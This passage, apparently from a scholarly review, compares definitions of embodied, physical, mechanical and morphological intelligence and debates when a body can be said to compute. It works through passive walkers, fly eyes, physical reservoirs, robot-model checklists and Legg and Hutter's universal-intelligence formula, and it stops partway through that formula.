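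Later definitions of embodied intelligence still involve the controller, the body and the environment, but they differ on what kind of thing it is. One common definition treats it as an approach to research, in which scientists study or design intelligent behaviour through the tight coupling that an agent's body, senses and brain allow between the agent and its environment. A shorter definition from soft robotics, where engineers build machines from flexible materials, treats it as a property: intelligence that requires a body and makes use of it. A laboratory can follow the research approach even if its robots have little embodied intelligence in the second sense.

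The adjective "embodied" is also ambiguous. *Embodied AI as Science* points out that it can describe either the model a researcher builds, meaning a physical robot, or the kind of cognition the model represents. A computer simulation of an infant learning to reach for toys is embodied only in the second sense.

### Physical and mechanical intelligence

Sitti defines physical intelligence as the physical encoding of sensing, actuation, control, memory, logic, computation, adaptation, learning and decision-making in an agent's body. He uses "embodied intelligence" for the coupling between body, brain and environment, and "physical intelligence" for the body's contribution alone. An account of how the Cornell robot's controller times its signals to the swinging legs is therefore about embodied intelligence, while an account of just the legs is about physical intelligence.

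Some of his examples have no brain. The artist Theo Jansen builds person-sized legged machines that walk along beaches on wind power and use purely mechanical parts to detect and avoid sea water. In other examples, the body does one job that a controller would otherwise do. A small flapping robot has a tuned spring at the base of each wing that rotates the wing at the right moment in every stroke. The robot therefore needs no motor or control signal for that rotation, but it also cannot change the timing.

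Sitti argues that physical intelligence matters more as machines shrink. A robot measured in centimetres or metres has room for processors and batteries, so computation dominates, and a well-designed body mainly simplifies that computation. At a few millimetres, the body becomes as important as the processor. An insect-sized flying robot needs a fast, low-power chip, but also sensors that filter signals in their own hardware and a shell that survives crashes. When Sitti wrote in 2021, machines smaller than a millimetre could not carry their own computer or power supply. A swimming robot the size of a cell would have to draw energy from its surroundings and use materials that respond to chemicals or other stimuli to find its way to a target such as a tumour.

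Sitti ties this argument to what engineers could fit into a given space with the technology of the time. A smaller processor would shift the balance without making any material less capable. He also mentions an exception to the rule about size. Extreme heat or radiation can stop electronics from working, so even a large machine in a damaged nuclear plant may have to rely on its body.

**Mechanical intelligence** is usually a narrower term. Engineers use it for structures that adapt to their circumstances passively and automatically, without sensors, electronics or a control program. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a robotic gripper that comes close, a bag of ground coffee that flows around an object when a robot presses it down. A pump then sucks out the air, the grains jam together, and the bag grips the object. The bag fits itself to the object without sensing or calculation, but the pump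 needs power and something has to switch it on. This meaning leaves out much of what Sitti includes, such as a microscopic swimmer that follows a chemical signal.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer also use the term "intelligence by mechanics" when a body's shape and materials take over work that people normally attribute to a brain or controller. They use "morphological computation" as a synonym, though researchers dispute whether such bodies compute anything.

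A newer term sets a higher bar. Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues (2026), in *Material-Based Intelligence*, complain that most "smart" materials merely react, for example by changing shape in an electric field. They reserve "material-based intelligence" for matter that meets three conditions:

- Information from the environment physically alters the material.
- Feedback within the material lets it regulate itself.
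- The material processes information on its own and acts on it to reach goals.

For Baulin and colleagues, material-based intelligence requires a demanding kind of memory, in which a past event changes how the material responds later. A scratch records an event, but they call it passive because it has no further effect on what the material does. They contrast it with bacteria that swim towards food, in which chemical changes to the receptors store how much food a bacterium has recently met and adjust how sensitive it is now. By Sitti's definition, a surface that cleans itself in the rain can contribute to a robot's physical intelligence. It would not have material-based intelligence unless the rain changed how it responded the next time. Baulin and colleagues concede that synthetic materials are still far from the autonomy of living things, so for now their term mostly describes a goal.

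### Measuring how well a body learns

None of these definitions includes a way to tell whether one body is more intelligent than another. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) suggested comparing bodies by giving them the same learning program and measuring how well and how quickly they learn new tasks. They call the result morphological intelligence, where "morphology" means a body's shape and structure.

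The bodies evolved in a physics simulator. Each had a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs on motorised hinges, always with matching left and right sides. An evolutionary run began with 576 random bodies. A neural network controlled each body, starting with random settings and learning from rewards over 5 million interactions with the simulated world. The reward it earned towards the end of training was the body's fitness.

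The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random and copied the fittest with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs or a narrower range of movement at a joint. Each copy had to learn from scratch, because it inherited only its parent's body. It replaced the oldest body in the population. The experiment trained 4,000 bodies over about ten generations on average, in under 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

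Gupta and colleagues evolved separate populations in three worlds. The first had flat ground. The second had hills, steps and rubble, rearranged every time. The third and hardest had the same obstacles plus a box that the agent had to push to a target. They took the ten best bodies from each world and trained each one from scratch five times on eight test tasks, including patrolling, exploring, climbing a slope and moving a ball.

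Bodies from the hardest world outperformed bodies from flat ground in seven of the eight tasks. Only two tasks involved moving objects, so the advantage was not limited to that skill. When the researchers cut training to 1 million interactions, bodies from both of the harder worlds beat those from flat ground by a wider margin. Because every controller was trained from scratch, the differences came from the bodies.

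Evolution also favoured fast learners, although fitness depended only on the reward at the end of training. Within ten generations, the average time to reach a fixed level of performance had halved. In one lineage, an eighth-generation body matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance with a fifth of the training. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, a century-old conjecture that evolution can gradually make innate what earlier generations had to learn.

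Gupta and colleagues think the better bodies were easier to control because they were more stable and wasted less energy. Efficient bodies did learn faster, but that is a correlation. To confirm the explanation, somebody would have to change a body's stability or efficiency without changing anything else about it.

The experiment turns a vague phrase into an operational definition, but the scores depend on choices such as the tasks and the learning algorithm, and different choices might change how the bodies rank. The definition applies only to agents with a body that can be varied and a controller that learns, so the passive walker, which has no controller, has no score.

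*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* uses "morphological intelligence" for a different quantity, performance after learning minus performance before, which it calls the learning delta. If one body improves from 10 points to 60 and another from 40 to 80, the first has the larger delta (50 against 40), but the second performs better after learning. A paper that reports "morphological intelligence" therefore needs to specify which of these it measured.

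Influences other than the body can also affect the delta. In a control experiment, the researchers gave each new robot a random body but kept its inherited brain. The delta still grew over the generations, though less steeply than when the bodies evolved. Random bodies do not improve over generations, so something else must have caused that growth, most plausibly the inherited brains.

### Embodied AI and physical AI

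In machine learning, "embodied AI" is the name of a field. According to Hoffmann and Patni, its researchers came from computer vision, language processing and machine learning, and now connect their large models to robots. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, include virtual avatars among the field's agents, but Pfeifer and Bongard would call an avatar disembodied.

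"Physical AI" is a newer term, and its meaning is less settled. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team begins *Physical AI* (2026) by conceding that the field has no agreed definition. The team defines it as an artificial system's capacity to perceive the state of the physical world, keep track of what its actions are likely to do there, and intervene through physical equipment, using feedback to reach its objectives. The team counts a traffic system that monitors roads, changes the signals and checks the effect on queues, as well as a learned controller that shaped the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, though neither is a robot in the ordinary sense. A simulated household robot does not qualify, because it changes nothing outside the computer.

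The Shanghai team reserves "physical intelligence" for more general use and notes that Sitti's sense is narrower. Other writers use the phrase for the goal of learned robot control. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes combining large pretrained models with robotics as a leap toward "general-purpose physical intelligence". A robot with a plain rigid arm controlled entirely by a large model could have a great deal of this intelligence but very little of the kind Sitti means.

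The table sorts four machines by these definitions, taking "embodied" in Pfeifer and Bongard's sense and "physical intelligence" in Sitti's.

| Machine | Embodied | Physical intelligence | Embodied AI | Physical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive walker on a slope | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated robot in a virtual house | No | No | Yes | No |
| Traffic signals that adapt to queues | Unclear: no single body | No | No | Yes |
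| Robot arm run by a large model | Yes | Only what the arm itself contributes | Yes | Yes, if it uses feedback |

### How embodied are the new robots?

The robot arm counts as embodied in the table because it is a physical machine that acts on its surroundings. Hoffmann and Patni apply a stricter test, using a checklist they drew up from the work of Pfeifer and his co-authors. They compared robot models published between 2022 and 2024 against it and concluded that these robots are only "weakly embodied".

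One example is RT-X, a model trained on data from many kinds of robot. It receives recent images from a camera over the robot's shoulder and an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit". It produces seven numbers that set the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Each number can take 256 values, so if the arm's reach along one direction is a metre, the smallest step is about 4 millimetres. Models of this type issue three to ten commands a second. The commands do not refer to the robot's joints or to the forces between the gripper and the object.

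The checklist starts from the premise that behaviour comes from the interaction of controller, body and environment, and its other items follow from that. Hoffmann and Patni say that in the robots under review, behaviour comes from the model, which can plan a whole task in advance and then has to keep its representation of the world up to date.

**The body should make control easier.** Most of the robots are wheeled platforms or arms with two-fingered grippers, whose dynamics do little to help with control. A model that specifies only where the gripper should go could not exploit a springy joint even if the robot had one.

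**The sensors' shape and placement should make perception easier.** A housefly's eye has more closely spaced facets at the front than at the sides. During straight flight, nearby objects to the side sweep across the view faster than objects ahead. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the fly can use the same motion-detecting circuit across the whole eye. Large vision models are designed for ordinary camera images and would gain little from such an eye.

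**The agent should act in order to perceive.** People turn an object over to find out what it is. The robot models learn mostly from recordings made while a person drives the robot by remote control. Hoffmann and Patni compare this with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in darkness and then let one group walk around an apparatus that carried the other group through similar scenes. Only the kittens that had walked passed later tests of visually guided behaviour. Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a robot's recordings can include the motor commands and the carried kittens had no access to theirs. But the robot still cannot try an action of its own and see what follows.

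**Many loosely connected processes should run at once.** An animal's reflexes, muscles and plans work at different speeds, whereas the robot models typically have a single loop from camera to motor that runs at one speed.

Brain, body and senses should match in complexity. A very large model that sends a few coarse commands to a simple arm is badly mismatched with it.

The checklist also explains a result that seems to count against its supporters' view. Hoffmann and Patni report that a single trained controller works with robot arms, four-legged robots, quadcopters and wheeled bases, which should not be possible if different bodies need different brains. They answer that the controller succeeds because its embodiment is shallow. The designers reduced every robot to the coordinates of its gripper or its centre of mass, so the model never had to deal with the differences between their bodies.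 This reply is convincing for the systems they describe, but it also implies that a good deal of useful robot behaviour is possible when designers hide the body's details from the model.

As of late 2026, the robots still fail parts of the test. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* grades robot autonomy from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where the robot copes with any environment. It places the leading models that follow spoken or written instructions at level 3. They can complete multi-step tasks under moderate variation, but a person has to step in when they ask for help. According to the survey, they lack active perception and cannot diagnose their own errors on the spot. It found no evidence of level 4, which is sustained work without anyone on site, across any broad, validated range of tasks.

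The survey argues for its own remedy, a cycle of planning, acting and checking, so it may overstate the faults of existing models. It also calls them "open-loop", meaning that they carry out movements without using the results to correct those movements. That label is too strong for a model like RT-X, which keeps receiving new images. But if the survey is right about active perception, the newer models fail that item of the checklist much as the older ones did.

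There has been some progress on other items. *Physical AI* covers training that improves a robot's controller through the outcomes of the robot's own actions, which weakens the comparison with the passive kittens. It also covers touch in many-fingered hands, and separate controllers that take commands from a task model and handle balance and contact themselves. Robots with these separate controllers have more than one control loop, running at more than one speed. Hoffmann and Patni had suggested a similar division of labour, modelled on the way an animal's brain sends simple commands to its spinal cord.

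The items about the shape of the body and its sensors are harder to satisfy because they conflict with how the field gets its data. Robot data are scarce, so researchers pool recordings from many machines. Hoffmann and Patni argue that the more varied the bodies a shared model represents, the less each robot gains from sharing it. Designers can avoid this loss by hiding the differences between bodies or by using one standard robot, but either choice leaves an unusual body little to contribute.

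The checklist's items concern how a robot produces its behaviour, so they belong with definitions based on a system's mechanism. A robot can fail the checklist and still do its job. For example, a rigid arm controlled by an enormous model could clear a table but would fail most of the items. The passive walker is a clear example of a body that simplifies control, but it can only walk downhill. Hoffmann and Patni do make one claim about performance, that treating the body as an uninteresting accessory will eventually hold robots back. Researchers could test this by giving the same learning program a standard arm and an arm designed for the task, then comparing how fast it learns with each, as Gupta and colleagues did with their simulated bodies.

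## Checking whether the definitions tell systems apart

A definition helps someone compare two systems only if it excludes some systems and covers a different set from competing definitions. If every intelligent system had physical intelligence, the term wouldn't distinguish a robot from any other intelligent system. If physical and embodied intelligence always occurred in the same systems, one of the terms would be redundant. Brock argues that the terms for bodily intelligence meet neither condition.

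### The argument that everything is physical and embodied

Brock's target is a leftover of mind-body dualism, the old philosophical view that mental processes are not physical. He doesn't accuse his colleagues of holding that view. He thinks they have kept a similar division between brain and body and built their vocabulary on it. In steps, his argument runs:

1. The terms depend on dividing an agent into a brain, or a processor, and a body. Computational and neural intelligence go to the brain, physical and mechanical intelligence go to the body, and embodied intelligence concerns how the two work together.
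2. Brain and body are both physical, and so is a processor. The word "physical" therefore cannot separate them.
3. Every intelligence needs something physical to run on. A thought changes nerve cells and a calculation changes the state of a chip, so no intelligence is disembodied.
4. A processor also works by its shape and material. It can add numbers only because its makers arranged different materials in a particular pattern, so "morphological" does not separate it from a hand or a clock.
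5. The terms therefore draw no real line between systems, and "physical intelligence" becomes another name for intelligence.

Steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, but step 5 follows only if the terms are taken literally. Sitti defines physical intelligence as what an agent's body contributes, not as any intelligence that is physical. This definition leaves out the processor, so it still excludes something even if the term is badly named.

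So the argument depends on whether anyone can draw a line between brain and body. Brock doubts that anyone can, at least for the abilities that matter. The retina starts to process an image before any signal leaves the eye, and memory works only because the senses have already filtered what reaches it. Müller and Hoffmann, in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), agree that brain and body are too intertwined in animals to separate cleanly. But they note that in a conventional robot the controller is a computer and the body is a separate device. The objection to talk of physical intelligence is therefore much stronger for an octopus than for a robot arm.

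The complaint about overlap is harder to answer. Brock cites a soft-robotics paper that lists physical intelligence, sensor design and learning as separate aspects of embodied intelligence, although Sitti counts sensing and learning as parts of physical intelligence. Brock also says that people have been building clever behaviour into mechanisms for thousands of years, and that much of what these terms cover might be mechanical engineering.

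### Sorting systems by how they compute

Brock would rather ask how an agent computes than where in the agent the computing happens. A computational paradigm, in his sense, is a way of computing that exploits one kind of physical process. He lists six:

- Digital computation switches currents on and off.
- Analog computation uses quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltages.
- Quantum computation uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales.
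- Mechanical computation uses force and movement.
- Morphological computation uses soft or springy materials, in combination with a controller.
- Neural computation uses networks of neurons.

He thinks that all six can probably compute the same things in principle, but that each makes different problems easy. Programmers can change a digital program quickly, but they have to represent uncertainty explicitly. A soft material handles uncertainty by deforming everywhere at once, but its "program" is its shape, which is hard to change.

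*Multiple computational paradigms*, a web page from Science of Intelligence, the Berlin research cluster that includes Brock, illustrates this with a hand picking something up, much as Pfeifer and Bongard did. The brain only has to bring the hand close to the object, and the soft fingers form the grip. A soft robotic hand built on the same idea turned a variety of objects with identical control signals.

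This scheme can distinguish systems that the term "embodied" groups together, such as two kinds of robot arm. If an arm is very stiff and has strong motors that a program corrects many times a second, the program determines nearly everything the arm does, and Brock finds no significant mechanical computation in it. An arm with compliant joints, whose movements depend on what it touches, does a good deal of mechanical computation.

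But the paradigms also overlap. Brock calls mechanical computation a form of analog computation, and says morphological computation can be seen as a narrower kind of mechanical computation, so one spring may count as all three. Language models are hard to place too, because Brock describes the neural paradigm partly by the physics of living cells and partly by the methods programmers use to train artificial networks. A language model fits only the second part, and its chips are digital.

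Paradigms alone do not identify intelligence, since a pocket calculator is digital and a door spring is mechanical. Brock proposes that intelligence is a subset of all computations, marked out by properties that researchers have yet to find, and he says that this cannot be called a definition until they find them. The overlap between paradigms matters because his first candidate property is the use of several paradigms at once. A language model has that property if it counts as both digital and neural, but not if an artificial neural network counts only as a digital program.

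Another of his candidates is that the parts of an intelligent system can exchange many kinds of information and adjust to one another in ways nobody planned. When biologists grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail, the tissue connected it to the nervous system, and the tadpole began responding to light that reached the new eye. He also suggests that intelligent computation takes place partly in the environment. He rejects another candidate, that similar things behave similarly, because nearly every physical process has that property. He admits that a sharp boundary may never be found, in which case intelligence would just be a form of complex computation.

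### When a physical system computes

Brock's scheme needs an idea of computation broad enough to cover a soft fingertip. But if that idea covers everything, "mechanical computation" will exclude no more than "physical" did. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) object that pancomputationalism, the view that every physical process is a computation, is either false or trivial. If "computation" just means "physical process", calling something a computation adds no information.

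By their account, a physical system computes when something uses it to predict the result of an abstract process, such as a sum. Someone who adds 2 and 3 on a calculator encodes the sum as key presses, the circuits change state, and the person decodes a pattern of lights as 5. The person never does the sum. They trust the result because engineers have established that the physical route and the arithmetical route end in the same place. Horsman and colleagues set four requirements:

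- People have tested a theory of the device and have confidence in it.
- There is a way to encode a problem in the device's starting state and to decode an answer from its final state.
- The device has at least one physical operation that turns input states into output states.
- The physical route and the abstract route agree, to within an acceptable error.

Something must do the encoding and decoding, and Horsman and colleagues call it a computational entity. It need not be human or conscious. They also rule out a common way of claiming that unusual materials compute, in which someone lets a stone or a soap film change, compares its first and last states, and then picks a calculation that connects the two. This nearly always succeeds because a physical state can be represented in so many ways. If people need to see the final state before deciding which calculation took place, they haven't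 used the system to predict anything.

By this standard, the same process can be computing on one occasion and not on another. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, give the example of a slime mould in a maze with food at the entrance and the exit. After eight hours, the mould lay along only the shortest route. This was an experiment while researchers were finding out how the mould behaves. Once they trust the result, a mould is computing when they use it to find a route they do not know.

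The same chapter separates computing from the rest of engineering by its goal. Someone who uses a computer wants an abstract answer to an abstract problem, whereas an engineer who builds a bridge wants to turn an abstract design into a physical object.

### The walker, the eye and the reservoir

Müller and Hoffmann used this criterion to examine the idea that a good body "offloads" computation from the brain. They point out that offloading could mean either that the body reduces the total amount of computation a task needs or that it takes over a share of an unchanged total. The body itself has to compute only in the second case.

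Müller and Hoffmann argue that the passive dynamic walker, a motorless pair of legs that can walk down a slope, is just a physical system and doesn't compute. It is a favourite example of offloading, because supporters reason that balancing on two legs takes computation, so the walker's body must be doing it. But nobody encodes a problem in the walker's starting position or reads an answer from its final one. McGeer, who developed the first of these machines, wrote equations to explain their motion and did not use the walker to solve them. If somebody did release a walker to find out what the equations predict, it would count as a computer by the same reasoning as the slime mould. The walker also has no brain to offload computation from.

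Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, also concludes that the walker is not a computing device, but without asking whether anybody uses it. In a computing device, it does not matter what carries a signal as long as the next part responds correctly. A thermostat, for example, can register that a room is warm enough as a voltage or as light in a fibre. The walker depends on gravity, and no other signal could replace it.

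The idea of offloading also fits badly when a body has a controller, though it is easier to imagine there. A gecko climbs glass because fine structures on its feet touch the surface so closely that weak forces between molecules hold it up. Müller and Hoffmann observe that with different feet it would fall off, however big its brain was. They also describe a simulation in which researchers varied the link lengths, friction and stiffness of a four-link pendulum that had to keep its balance, and trained controllers for each version. Some bodies needed only a simple controller. But the best body depended on the controller, and complex controllers did much better than simple ones across the bodies. These results are hard to describe as a fixed amount of computation moving from controller to body.

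The housefly's eye is a better candidate because the uneven spacing of its facets makes a trigonometric correction. Suppose a fly moves straight ahead at speed v, and an object lies at distance D and at an angle φ from the direction of flight. The object's image then crosses the eye at an angular speed of (v/D) × sin φ. To judge the distance from that speed, the fly would have to correct for sin φ. But the angle between neighbouring facets grows in proportion to sin φ. The time an image takes to pass from one facet to the next is that angle divided by the angular speed, so the sines cancel and the time depends only on D and v.

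For example, suppose a fly moves at 1 metre per second and an object is 1 metre away, with facets 2° apart at the side of the eye and 1° apart at 30° from the front. The object's image takes about 35 milliseconds to pass between facets in both places. If the facets were 2° apart everywhere, it would take about 70 milliseconds at 30°, and a fly that didn't correct for this would judge the object to be twice as far away.

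Müller and Hoffmann accept that the eye does part of a transformation that neurons would otherwise have to do. But they don't call this computing in the strict sense, because the process starts with objects in the world, not with an abstract problem that somebody encodes. They describe the eye as a body that makes perception easier, whereas the walker's and the gecko's bodies make control easier.

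Miłkowski finds this reason obscure, since a problem can be both abstract and practical, as Turing's work on the Enigma cipher was. He accepts sense organs as parts of ordinary computing systems, but doubts that they take over computation from anything else. A cricket's ears respond mainly to sounds between 4 and 5 kilohertz, which helps a female track a singing male. A robot cricket with a standard microphone, sensitive from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz, would have to filter out all other sounds. With ears like a cricket's, it would have much less to filter, so the calculation disappears rather than moving to the ears. The fly's sine correction arguably disappears in the same way.

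The only bodies that Müller and Hoffmann accept as computing are physical reservoirs. The idea comes from research on neural networks, where a reservoir is a large network with random, fixed connections. Each input affects the network for a while, so its state at any moment is a complicated mixture of recent inputs. Training adjusts only a readout, which is a weighted sum of the network's signals. A physical object can replace the network because the reservoir only has to respond in a rich, nonlinear way, and its response to each input has to fade over time. Researchers have used a bucket of water and a silicone arm modelled on an octopus's, as well as simulated masses and springs.

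In a small example of what the object contributes, once a second a motor either pushes a soft arm or leaves it alone, and the readout has to report whether the last two inputs were different. The latest input is u and the one before is v, with 1 for a push and 0 for none. No weighted sum of u and v works, because weights that give 1 for a single push give 2 for two pushes. But the arm is still moving from the earlier push when the next one arrives. If one sensor still registers v, and another responds only when two pushes overlap, the second sensor in effect measures u × v. The readout can then compute u + v − 2uv, which is 0 for no pushes, 1 for one push and 0 for two. The arm supplies the memory and the multiplication, so training has to find only three weights.

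Here a person sets an abstract task, encodes it as an input and decodes the result. Müller and Hoffmann report that simulated networks of dozens of masses and springs, with the readout's signal fed back in, reproduced several mathematical oscillations and generated movement patterns for four quadruped gaits. A simulated octopus arm reproduced the same oscillations. Their one reservation is that nobody designed these bodies to compute. Bodies of human size are also slow and noisy, and are usually needed for other tasks.

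### Whether bodies are there to compute

Hoffmann (2025) took a firmer position eight years later in *The body is not there to compute*. He says that physical reservoirs of this kind have not progressed from demonstrations to practical technology. He accepts that a well-designed body simplifies control, but argues that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to act robustly in the world using as little energy as possible.

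His article is a comment on *Informational Embodiment* (Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi, 2024), not a reply to Brock, whom he does not cite. *Informational Embodiment* treats a body as a communication channel and compares bodies by how much information they can carry. By this measure, a motor with 1,024 positions is equivalent to ten motors that are either on or off, or to five motors with four positions each, because 2¹⁰ and 4⁵ both equal 1,024. The paper proposes designing bodies that carry as much information as possible with few parts, which means removing redundancy.

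Hoffmann thinks this would make a body brittle. Redundancy lets an animal do the same thing in several ways, so it can cope when one fails. He suggests the passive walker as a test of whether information theory can be used to explain or design a body. McGeer explained the walker with the equations of motion, and it is not obvious that counting its possible states would show whether it stays upright.

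Hoffmann's argument is about what bodies are for, so it does not show that a body cannot compute, and the silicone arm is evidence that one can. The claim that bodies rarely compute comes from the 2017 analysis, which examined four families of well-known examples. Those examples are enough to show that people apply the label too freely, but not to show how often bodies compute.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the centrifugal governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, and when it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Müller and Hoffmann say that the governor is not a computer, even though a computer could replace it by measuring the speed, calculating a response and setting the valve. Brock finds it implausible that the same function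 should count as computation in one device but not in the other.

His principle counts too many things as computing. An overflow hole and a computer-controlled drain can both stop a bath from overflowing, so his principle implies that the hole computes. But it's not obvious that the governor is like the hole. The angle of its arms indicates the engine's speed, and an engineer could replace the arms with an electric sensor and a wire without changing the rest of the engine. By Miłkowski's test, the governor looks more like a thermostat than like the walker.

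Under a later version of Horsman's framework, the governor might also count as a computer. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, argue that a bacterium can be the user of its own computer. In their simplified example, a receptor at the front detects food and releases a chemical. A pathway turns this into another chemical at the rear, which switches on the motor that drives the bacterium forward. They call this computing because the signal is arbitrary, as other species use different molecules for the same job. They leave open whether a machine could count as the user of its own controller. If it could, the steam engine might be the governor's user.

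### Does the computational view still exclude anything?

Brock starts from pancomputationalism but counts a physical process as computation only if it contributes to the behaviour of the agent under study and falls under one of the paradigms. He rejects the demand for encoding and decoding, because a soft foot can settle usefully on rough ground even if its position doesn't represent a number and nobody predicted it.

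These limits exclude gas clouds in a distant galaxy, which make no difference to a robot and so compute nothing for it, but they exclude very little within the agent. Friction under the feet and the weight of the legs both contribute to walking, so neither is excluded. Brock sometimes says that the process must have been included deliberately, which would rule out accidents. But it would also rule out animals, his main examples, because nobody deliberately included anything in them. The paradigms don't exclude much either, since he says that the mechanical one covers, in principle, all of physics.

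So he avoids the claim that everything in the universe computes, but his definition still implies that every part of an agent that contributes to its behaviour computes. Saying that a gecko's foot computes then adds nothing to saying that it holds the gecko up. His example of the soft hand fails Horsman and colleagues' requirements for the same reason as the walker. The goal is to turn an object round, and nobody decodes an answer from the object.

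Miłkowski argues that the criterion from Horsman and colleagues does not exclude trivial cases. If a stone does nothing for six seconds, someone with a clock can label its state each second as "start", "has read r", "has read ro", and so on, until the stone has apparently read the word "robot" just as a simple program would. Horsman and colleagues block many such tricks by requiring a general representation that needs no adjustment after the event, but this rule governs how people choose labels and is not part of the formal scheme. Miłkowski adds a requirement that each state must cause the next, which the stone's labelled states do not satisfy.

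He also objects to requiring an outside observer, because a homing missile that killed every living observer would not stop computing at that moment. This objection probably doesn't rule out Horsman's framework, because its user can be a machine, and the missile might encode and decode its own signals.

The paradigms remain useful even if most bodies do not compute. The example of the hand is just as informative if one says that soft fingers determine the grip so the brain does not have to. Calling this "computation" also suggests that brain and body contribute amounts of the same thing, which could be added up, but neither Brock nor his critics offer a unit for measuring it.

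### Five systems against the definitions

The table applies the published definitions to five systems. The language model takes in and produces only text. The robot arm is rigid, has a camera, and is controlled by a trained neural network. The neuron culture is a layer of living cells on electrodes, connected to a simulated game. The soft arm sits in a water tank, and a computer reads its sensors. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the matter, or that the answer depends on evidence missing from the description.

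| Definition | Language model on a server | Passive walker | Robot arm run by a learned model | Neuron culture | Soft arm used as a reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Physical" or "embodied", taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embodied (Pfeifer and Bongard) | No | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Physical intelligence (Sitti) | No | Yes | A little | Open | Yes |
| Mechanical intelligence | No | Yes | No | No | Open |
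| Morphological intelligence (Gupta and colleagues) | No score | No score | Needs a test | No score | Open |
| Computational intelligence (IEEE) | Yes | No | Yes | Open | Open |
| Neural intelligence (Sitti) | No | No | No | Open | No |
| Neural intelligence, living or artificial | Yes | No | Yes | Open | Open |
| Synthetic biological intelligence (Kagan and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, by purpose | No |
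| Embodied AI | No | No | Yes | Open | No |
| Physical AI (Shanghai team) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Computing, by the four requirements | Yes | No | Processor yes, arm no | Open | Yes |
| Computational paradigm | Digital, perhaps neural | Mechanical | Digital, perhaps neural | Neural and digital | Mechanical and digital |

Every row except the first excludes at least one system, so Brock's charge holds for the literal meanings of the words but not for the published definitions. Some of the exclusions are easy to dispute, though. The language model fails Pfeifer and Bongard's definition because they class computer programs as disembodied. Someone could argue that it meets the definition by treating the system as the server that runs the program, since the server is a physical machine that receives and sends signals.

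His criticism that the definitions overlap is better supported. Pfeifer and Bongard's definition of embodied intelligence and Sitti's definition of physical intelligence classify four of the systems the same way and differ only in degree on the rigid arm. The two definitions of neural intelligence, by contrast, share a name but classify the language model differently.

Of the definitions in the table, only the literal reading clearly applies to both the language model and the walker. The walker qualifies under definitions based on the body, and the language model qualifies under those based on the program or its network. Anyone who says that one is more intelligent than the other is therefore using a definition that is not in the table.

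The neuron culture has the most open entries, for different reasons. Sitti's definition of physical intelligence does not specify whether loose neurons count as a brain or a body, so no experiment will settle that question. Whether the culture computes depends partly on evidence. The electrodes provide a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, but Horsman and colleagues also require a theory of the device that people can trust for inputs they have not yet tried. Until researchers have such a theory for the culture, running it is an experiment rather than a computation.

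## Choosing one definition that covers both systems

A definition that applies only to living cells, or only to bodies, can't be used to compare a language model with a neuron culture. Several researchers have proposed definitions meant to cover every kind of system. These rank systems differently, so anyone who adopts one needs a reason to prefer it.

### What makes a definition good

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with the word "probability", which scholars defined in conflicting ways. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes how he dealt with it. Carnap called the task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. Because the everyday concept is vague, nobody can show that a replacement is right or wrong. They can only ask whether it is more satisfactory than another.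 Carnap set four requirements:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps scientists to state many general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as possible.

The everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals as well. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, which is less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful. But a definition can also stray too far from ordinary usage. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

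Carnap also examined what scholars had been trying to define as "probability". He concluded that the word stood for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run relative frequency of an event, and that no broader concept could include both. Much of the dispute had therefore been between people talking about different things.

Wang applies the four requirements to intelligence. He takes similarity to mean that a definition must fit ordinary people, allow for animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts a list. Exactness rules out definitions that use "mind" or "thinking" without first defining those words, and if intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should help determine the degree. Researchers can use a fruitful definition to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Wang admits that the requirements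 often conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively.

Chen adds that a definition used to compare people and machines must use words that mean the same thing for both. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this requirement, while "memory" fails it because an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Reward" raises the same problem with a neuron culture, because it is a number for a program but has to be some pattern of electrical stimulation for the cells.

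### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
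- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
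- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

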